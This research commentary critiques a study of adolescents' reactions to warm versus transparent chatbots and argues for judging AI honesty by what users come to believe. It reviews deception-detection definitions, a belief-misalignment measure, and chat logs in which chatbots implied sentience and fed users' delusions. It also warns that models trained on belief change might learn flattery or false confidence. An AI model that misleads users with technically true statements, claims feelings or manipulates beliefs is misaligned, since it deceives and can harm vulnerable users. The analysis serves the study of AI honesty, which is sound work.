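Kim and colleagues conclude that adolescents found the two chatbots similarly helpful, because the difference in helpfulness ratings wasn't statistically significant in their main analysis (p = 0.082). They suggest that chatbots can therefore remind young people of their limits without seeming less useful. The ratings don't support that, because the gap in helpfulness is larger than the gap in trust, and they treat the trust gap as a real difference.

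A simple calculation gives the same answer. Even if each adolescent's two helpfulness ratings were uncorrelated, the 95% interval for the difference would run from about 0.23 to 0.59 points. A positive correlation between the ratings would make the interval narrower. The difference was statistically significant in four of the paper's seven supplementary analyses.

The main analysis may have missed it because of how it adjusted for characteristics such as age and gender. Schneider, Avivi-Reich and Mozuraitis (2015), in *A cautionary note on the use of the Analysis of Covariance (ANCOVA)*, warn that when each person gives several ratings, researchers must subtract the average from each characteristic before adjusting for it. Otherwise, a test that adjusts for age in effect compares the two chatbots for someone aged zero, which can hide a real difference.

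Kim and colleagues don't mention this step. Their test statistic for human-likeness also ranged from about 5 to over 100 depending on which characteristic they adjusted for. That range is suspicious because every adolescent rated both chatbots, so differences between adolescents can't explain the average gap.

### What the adolescents were reacting to

The transparent chatbot denied having feelings in only part of one sentence of a 179-word conversation, and the rest of the conversation also differed from the warm chatbot's. The warm chatbot used "I", praised the student and promised support, while the transparent one cited research and generalised about students. The student's wording also changed, from "Today was awful" to "Today wasn't good". Any of these differences could have lowered the ratings.

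Researchers could separate the effect of warmth from the effect of the statement about feelings by testing a warm and a neutral chatbot, each with and without the statement. The warm version with the statement would be especially useful because it would show whether a chatbot can be kind to an adolescent and still correct a mistaken belief.

The ratings are also weak evidence of whether adolescents believed that either chatbot had feelings, because the study did not ask them about this. The human-likeness score is the average of their ratings on five pairs of opposing descriptions, including fake/realistic and communicates poorly/communicates clearly. Only the pair "not aware/aware" is close to a question about a mind.

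The adolescents also didn't talk to either chatbot. They read about someone else's bad day, so their ratings of closeness are partly guesses about how they would feel. Jayathilake and Ma reviewed 35 studies of children who do use chatbots. Most lasted a single session or a few short ones, and only three were purely quantitative. The effect of hearing such a statement every day for months is therefore still unknown.

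When Kim and colleagues asked which chatbot people would choose, more adolescents than parents preferred the warm one. This comparison leaves out people who were unsure or wanted neither.

| Preferred chatbot | Adolescents, for themselves | Parents, for their child |
|---|---|---|
| Warm | 66.8% | 53.4% |
| Transparent | 13.8% | 28.8% |
| Both equally good | 19.4% | 17.8% |

The wording of the question may explain some of the gap. Parents chose between "the friendly 'best-friend' chatbot" and "the honest 'helper' chatbot", while adolescents saw only "Chatbot A" and "Chatbot B". The word "honest" could have drawn parents to the transparent chatbot, and "best-friend" could have put some of them off the warm one. Even so, just over half of the parents chose the warm chatbot. The comparison also leaves out 27 adolescents who wanted to talk to neither chatbot, compared with about 35 who chose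 the transparent one.

Adolescents who preferred the warm chatbot reported more stress and anxiety than those who preferred the transparent one, and their parents rated their family relationships lower. On scales with an average of 50 and a standard deviation of 10, they averaged 51.3 for anxiety, compared with 44.9, and 46.6 for family relationships, compared with 51.9. These figures are rough because few adolescents preferred the transparent chatbot, and they can't show whether unhappiness leads adolescents to want a warmer chatbot.

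Adolescents can prefer a warm chatbot without believing anything false about it. A lonely 13-year-old may know that a chatbot feels nothing and still like being told that it cares. But if lonely adolescents are the most likely to choose warm chatbots, researchers who test a disclosure should recruit enough of them to report their results separately.

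## Judging an AI's honesty by what its users come to believe

The outcome standard of honesty is the view that we should judge an AI's honesty partly by whether its users end up with true beliefs. The argument for it is that honesty requires not creating false impressions, and a chatbot can give people a false impression of itself without saying anything false. Checking that its sentences are true therefore isn't enough to show that it is honest.

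### Lying and misleading

Philosophers usually distinguish lying, which is saying something you believe to be false, from misleading, which is causing someone to believe something false. A true statement can mislead. Suppose a user asks her companion chatbot whether it thought about her overnight, and it answers, "I have our whole conversation from yesterday right here." The answer is true, but she will probably conclude that the chatbot did think about her, when it did nothing between her messages.

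Whether this was deception depends on the definition. *Evaluating & Reducing Deceptive Dialogue From Language Models with Multi-turn RL* (Abdulhai, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) reviews several. Critics of the traditional one, "to cause to believe what is false", think it is too broad because it covers honest mistakes. Some philosophers therefore require that the speaker intended the false belief, though others don't. Some also count staying silent while a person goes on believing something false.

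In October 2026, OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* reorganised the company's public description of intended model behaviour around five values. One is honesty and transparency, which according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) means being truthful about what the model knows, does and is uncertain about. This definition covers what the model says. Users' understanding comes under a separate value, human agency, which includes strengthening people's ability to understand and choose for themselves.

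Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, in the version published in January 2026, explicitly tells Claude not to try to create false impressions, whether by technically true statements, selective emphasis or other means. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, describes OpenAI's Model Spec as principles and rules of action, and Anthropic's constitution as emphasising character and virtue.

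A model could follow either document in good faith and still leave thousands of users with a false belief that nobody intended. If honesty depends only on intention, this model was honest but unclear. That is a reasonable use of the word, but it excuses the company only until a test shows that a sentence misleads people. If the company keeps the sentence after that, it can't call the resulting false beliefs accidental.

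### Deception without a false sentence

Researchers have tried to define deception precisely enough for a computer to detect it. Sahbane, Ward and Åslund (2023), in *Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception*, use a definition that Ward had developed with other colleagues. A speaker S deceives a target T about a proposition if three conditions hold:

- S intentionally causes T's decision.
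- T has a false belief about the proposition.
- S does not believe the proposition.

The definition describes belief and intention as patterns of behaviour. T believes a proposition if T acts as though it had observed that the proposition was true, and would have acted differently if it had observed that the proposition was false. S intends an outcome if S would have been willing to act differently if that outcome had been guaranteed whatever S did.

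Sahbane and colleagues illustrate this with a game. A signaller is strong 90% of the time and weak 10% of the time. An opponent wants to attack only a weak signaller, but sees only whether the signaller defends or retreats. A weak signaller prefers to retreat and gets one point for doing so, but it gets two points for not being attacked. If it retreats, it reveals that it is weak, is attacked and scores one. If it defends, the opponent doesn't attack and it scores two. It therefore defends, which deceives the opponent without either player saying anything.

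This definition is useful for AI systems because applying it doesn't require knowing what a system thinks. Its weakness is that a gamble can count as a belief. The opponent knows that one signaller in ten is weak, but by this definition still "believes" that the one in front of it is strong. Similarly, a user might know that an assistant gets 10% of answers wrong and accept them all because checking takes too long. By this definition, she would believe every answer. To find out whether a disclosure of the assistant's limits worked, researchers would still have to ask her how often she thinks it is wrong.

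### Measuring the distance from the truth

Abdulhai and colleagues propose a measure called belief misalignment, which is how much further a listener is from the truth after a conversation than before it:

belief misalignment = (1/n) × (‖φ − b(n)‖ − ‖φ − b(0)‖)

Here φ is a list of facts, each marked 1 if true and 0 if false. The listener's beliefs about them are b(0) at the start and b(n) at the end, where n is the number of turns the speaker took. The double bars mean adding up the differences between the two lists. A positive score means the listener ended up further from the truth.

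In one of the paper's examples, a house is big and quiet and has a backyard, but no garage or basement. The buyer starts out believing that it has all five features, and so is wrong about two. The seller describes the house truthfully, and the buyer ends up wrong about none. Over three turns, the score is (0 − 2)/3, or −0.67. An earlier measure, deceptive regret, adds up every change in belief, including improvements. The same honest seller scored 2 on that measure, near the top of its usual range of 0 to 2.5.

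To test the measures, Abdulhai and colleagues had language models talk to each other. One model played a seller, nutritionist, charity worker or negotiator, and another played the listener. A language model estimated the listener's beliefs after each turn. Twenty people then read 60 of the conversations in total and rated how deceptive each was.

| Measure | What it counts | Correlation with people's ratings |
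|---|---|---|
| Belief misalignment | Movement of the listener's beliefs away from the truth | 0.79 |
| Deceptive regret | Movement of the listener's beliefs in any direction | 0.74 |
| Deception count | Turns that an AI judge considers deceptive | 0.67 |
| Falsehood count | Turns that an AI judge considers false | 0.61 |
| Deception rating | An AI judge's rating of each turn from 1 to 5 | 0.58 |

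Belief misalignment correlated most strongly with the ratings of deception, but with only 60 conversations, the 95% interval for its correlation runs from about 0.67 to 0.87. Its lead over a measure that can't distinguish learning from being misled may be due to chance. The raters were also onlookers, so their ratings show which conversations seemed deceptive to readers, not what a person in the buyer's place would have believed.

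The scores are easy to misread because they were adjusted to fit a scale from 0 to 1. Models that nobody had told to deceive averaged 0.41, which doesn't necessarily mean they were moderately deceptive. In the house task, unadjusted scores usually ran from −1 to 0.5. If the researchers stretched that range evenly to fit 0 to 1, a conversation that left the buyer exactly as accurate as before would score 0.67. The house task's average of 0.42 would then correspond to about −0.37, which means that the typical buyer ended up closer to the truth. The paper's other headline figure, that models are deceptive in about 26% of turns, matches the average of the AI judge's deception count, so it doesn't measure listeners' beliefs.

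### Simulated listeners and real ones

An AI listener can misunderstand things that a person would not. In another of the paper's examples, a charity worker avoids mentioning that the charity has not yet helped 100 children. The conversation gets a high misalignment score of 0.25, which Abdulhai and colleagues attribute to such omissions. But the listener already believed that the charity had helped 100 children before the worker spoke, and the measure counts only changes in belief.

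Two other beliefs had changed. By the end, the listener wrongly thought that the charity had high administrative costs, which a deceptive fundraiser would not want a donor to believe. It also thought that the charity was not planning a community kitchen in Kenya, although the worker had talked about the kitchen in six of the seven replies shown. A human donor would be very unlikely to doubt the plan after that conversation. The score was high largely because the simulated listener failed to take in what it was told.

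The example also shows that a measure that counts only changes in belief will miss cases where an AI stays silent about a user's belief that it knows is false, even if that silence is deceptive.

Abdulhai and colleagues acknowledge that true statements can mislead. A seller might truthfully say that a house has many bathrooms, and a buyer might wrongly infer that it has many bedrooms. They left such cases out because human raters would have found them hard to judge, so the measure hasn't been tried on the kind of case that motivates the outcome standard.

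Simulated listeners are probably even less reliable for statements about AI. Developers train language models in how to answer questions about chatbot consciousness, so a simulated user's answer may reflect that training rather than what a person would conclude. Simulation is still a cheap way to search thousands of conversations for sentences that might mislead. A company could then test the worst ones on people and check how often the simulated listeners correctly predicted their answers.

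### How much false belief a statement causes

Suppose an assistant tells users, "I learned from millions of published documents." This is true, but the assistant doesn't check its answers against those documents or anything else. The company worries that the sentence makes people think it does. To test this, the company shows the sentence to a randomly chosen group of users, shows a control group an unrelated message of similar length, and asks everyone whether the assistant checks its facts before replying.

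In the control arm, 30% say yes, compared with 42% of users who saw the sentence. The sentence therefore accounts for 12 percentage points of false belief, and the other 30 would have been there without it. With 500 people in each arm, the 95% interval for the difference runs from about 6 to 18 points. With 100 in each, it runs from −1 to 25, so the company couldn't rule out that the sentence was harmless.

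The 12 points are a net figure. The sentence may have misled some users while prompting others to think harder and reach the right answer. If it corrected 3% of users, it must have misled 15%. The results alone show that it misled between 12% and 42% of users, but not which ones.

A third arm, with clearer wording, would tell the company what it could have achieved.

| What users saw | Share who believe the assistant checks its facts | Difference from the control arm |
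|---|---|---|
| An unrelated message | 30% | |
| "I learned from millions of published documents." | 42% | +12 points |
| "I learned from millions of published documents, but I don't check my answers against them." | 18% | −12 points |

Both sentences about the documents are true, but choosing one over the other makes a 24-point difference. A grader who checked only the sentences would have scored them the same.

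### What a speaker should answer for

Speakers are not responsible for every odd conclusion a listener draws. If one user decides from the sentence about documents that the assistant is a librarian in Ohio, the company has done nothing wrong. But a controlled experiment measures a tendency across many people, and a company can foresee a misreading that affects one user in eight. Some misreadings of chatbots are especially predictable. Khadangi (2026) argues in *We Built a Mirror and Mistook It for a Mind* that people make sense of first-person text about unease or fear by drawing on their own experience, and so supply the inner life they seem to find in it. This is a philosophical argument, not an experimental result, but if it is right, a designer who has a chatbot talk about its feelings should expect people to infer that it has a mind.

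Blame should also depend on how easily the speaker could have prevented the mistake. In the invented example, eight extra words would have prevented it. If every clearer wording had confused people about something else, the company would have a much better defence.

Users also arrive with false beliefs, which is why the company in the example isn't blamed for the control arm's 30%. It is harder to decide whether the company should correct those beliefs anyway. The case for correcting them is strong when the mistake could hurt someone, the company knows about it and a short sentence would help, and it is stronger if the company profits from the mistake. A company that merely stays silent about a harmless mistake hasn't deceived anyone in the ordinary sense, though some philosophers would say it has.

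When a claim is disputed, researchers can't measure how far a user's belief is from the truth. For claims about AI feelings, they have to compare the belief with something else, such as what scientists have established. They can also test whether a company is consistent. Peters compares the marketing of companion chatbots to what the philosopher Harry Frankfurt called bullshit, talk meant to impress by someone who doesn't care whether it is true. But Peters thinks the marketing is more calculated, because it carefully manages what different audiences will infer. Researchers could randomly assign people to see either Replika's advertising or its help page stating that it isn't sentient, then ask both groups how likely Replika is to have feelings. A large gap between the groups' answers would show that the company was leaving its audiences with different beliefs, whoever is right about AI consciousness.

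The most serious worry is what would happen if developers rewarded models for changing users' beliefs. Abdulhai and colleagues did something close to this when they trained a small Llama model to sell houses, with a penalty for belief misalignment. Its misalignment score was 0.11, compared with 0.49 for the standard version of the model. They call this a 77.6% reduction in deception, but percentages mean little on a scale whose zero is arbitrary. The trained model also scored lower on task success, at 0.40 compared with 0.53. Because the listener was another language model, the seller may have learned what changes that listener's beliefs. A model trained with human listeners might learn that flattery, repetition or false confidence gets people to the right answer fastest, and those techniques would work just as well for a wrong answer.

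Preventing all influence on people isn't a good solution. Sahbane and colleagues point out that removing an agent's incentive to influence a person also stops it from teaching or coordinating with that person. They tested this in a second game, where the agent could score only by telling another player which number to bet on. Without the incentive to influence that player, the agent learned nothing. Another method, which accepted a new strategy only if it passed a check for deception, found the best honest strategy in both games. But the games were tiny, and the check covered every possible situation, which no one could do for a chatbot.

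For now, it is safer to use users' beliefs to test a model than to train it. The test should also distinguish informing people from persuading them. Researchers could run an experiment in which an assistant claims to check its facts, and users can see either a record of the checks or a record showing that it made none. If the claim convinces as many people in the second case as in the first, it is persuading them rather than informing them. The researchers would have to explain the false claim to participants afterwards.

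### Why the whole conversation matters

Suppose a chatbot implies that it has feelings in one reply out of 100. A tester who examines a single reply will find nothing wrong 99% of the time. Someone who receives 200 replies has an 87% chance of seeing at least one such claim (1 − 0.99²⁰⁰), if the claims occur independently. But the claims probably cluster, because a chatbot's replies depend on what the user has said before.

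Moore, Anthis and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*, studied very long exchanges. They collected 391,562 messages from 19 users whose chatbot use had harmed them psychologically, by their own or their families' account. Most of the chats were with GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in 2024. A language model labelled the messages using 28 categories, including one for messages in which the chatbot claims or implies that it has emotions, consciousness or sentience. It applied that label to 21.2% of the chatbots' messages. Such messages, for example "This isn't standard AI behavior. This is emergence.", appeared in all but one of the 19 logs.

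Hundreds or thousands of later messages could have weakened the effect of an identity notice at the start of these conversations. One participant began by writing fiction with a chatbot and came to believe it was a sentient version of a character. A test that stopped after the first few replies would have recorded an ordinary writing session.

After a user expressed romantic interest, the chatbot was 3.9 times as likely as usual to claim or imply sentience within the next three messages. After a user treated it as a person, it was 2.3 times as likely. Testers who only ask a chatbot "Are you conscious?" will miss this behaviour, so they also need to test conversations in which the user is affectionate, lonely or already convinced it is conscious.

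We can't tell from the logs whether the chatbots' claims caused anyone's beliefs. A user who already thought the chatbot was conscious may have prompted it to make those claims, and the pattern after romantic messages fits that explanation. The user and the chatbot could also have encouraged each other. Messages implying sentience tended to come before longer stretches of conversation, but people already absorbed in the relationship would both invite such messages and keep talking.

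The study also has no comparison group. Moore and colleagues recruited people who reported harm, many of them through a support group, and excluded logs that didn't seem to show delusions, so every remaining user showed signs of them. Millions of other people may have read similar messages and been unaffected. To learn how much the messages raise the risk, researchers would need to know how often such messages appear in the chats of people who came to no harm.

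The 21.2% is uncertain. When the researchers compared the labels with their own judgements on 560 messages, they found only moderate agreement across all the categories (77.9%, Cohen's kappa 0.57). Calling the messages misrepresentations also assumes that the chatbots weren't sentient. Even without that assumption, the chatbots were claiming something that nobody had established.

An experiment could test whether these claims change what users believe without showing anyone more of them than they already see. A company whose chatbot sometimes implies that it has feelings could randomly give some users a version trained to do so less often, leave the rest with the current version, and compare what the two groups believe about the chatbot after a month. Any difference would show how much the conversations had been contributing to those beliefs, including replies that no reviewer would have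 flagged individually.

### A scorecard

A company can put these tests on one page. The last column continues the invented example of the assistant that learned from millions of documents.

| Part | Question | Evidence | Example result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truth of statements | Is everything the assistant says about itself accurate, including late in long conversations? | Test conversations compared with the company's own records | Pass: no false statements in 2,000 conversations |
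| Comprehension | Can users explain the statement and apply it to a new case? | Answers in their own words and scenarios | Pass: 93% understand that it describes how the assistant was trained |
| Accuracy of belief | Do users end up closer to the truth than a control arm? | A randomised experiment, with questions after a realistic amount of use | Fail: 42% believe that it checks its facts, compared with 30% |
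| Side effects | What else changed? | Questions about other beliefs, records of reliance, measures of distress | Fail: 20% check an important answer, compared with 28% |

The company shouldn't add the four results into a single score, because two passes could then hide that the statement misleads people. Each part also catches something the others miss. Abdulhai and colleagues describe a seller who lies that a small house is big, which leads the buyer to guess correctly that it has many bedrooms. If the buyer cares only about bedrooms, the lie might pass on belief, but it would fail on truth. A model that pressured users into the right belief might pass on truth and belief but fail on comprehension when users couldn't explain what they had agreed to.

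An outside auditor should be able to rerun the conversations. In this example, the company would replace the sentence with the clearer one and repeat all four tests, because a warning that the assistant doesn't check its answers could also make people distrust its correct answers.
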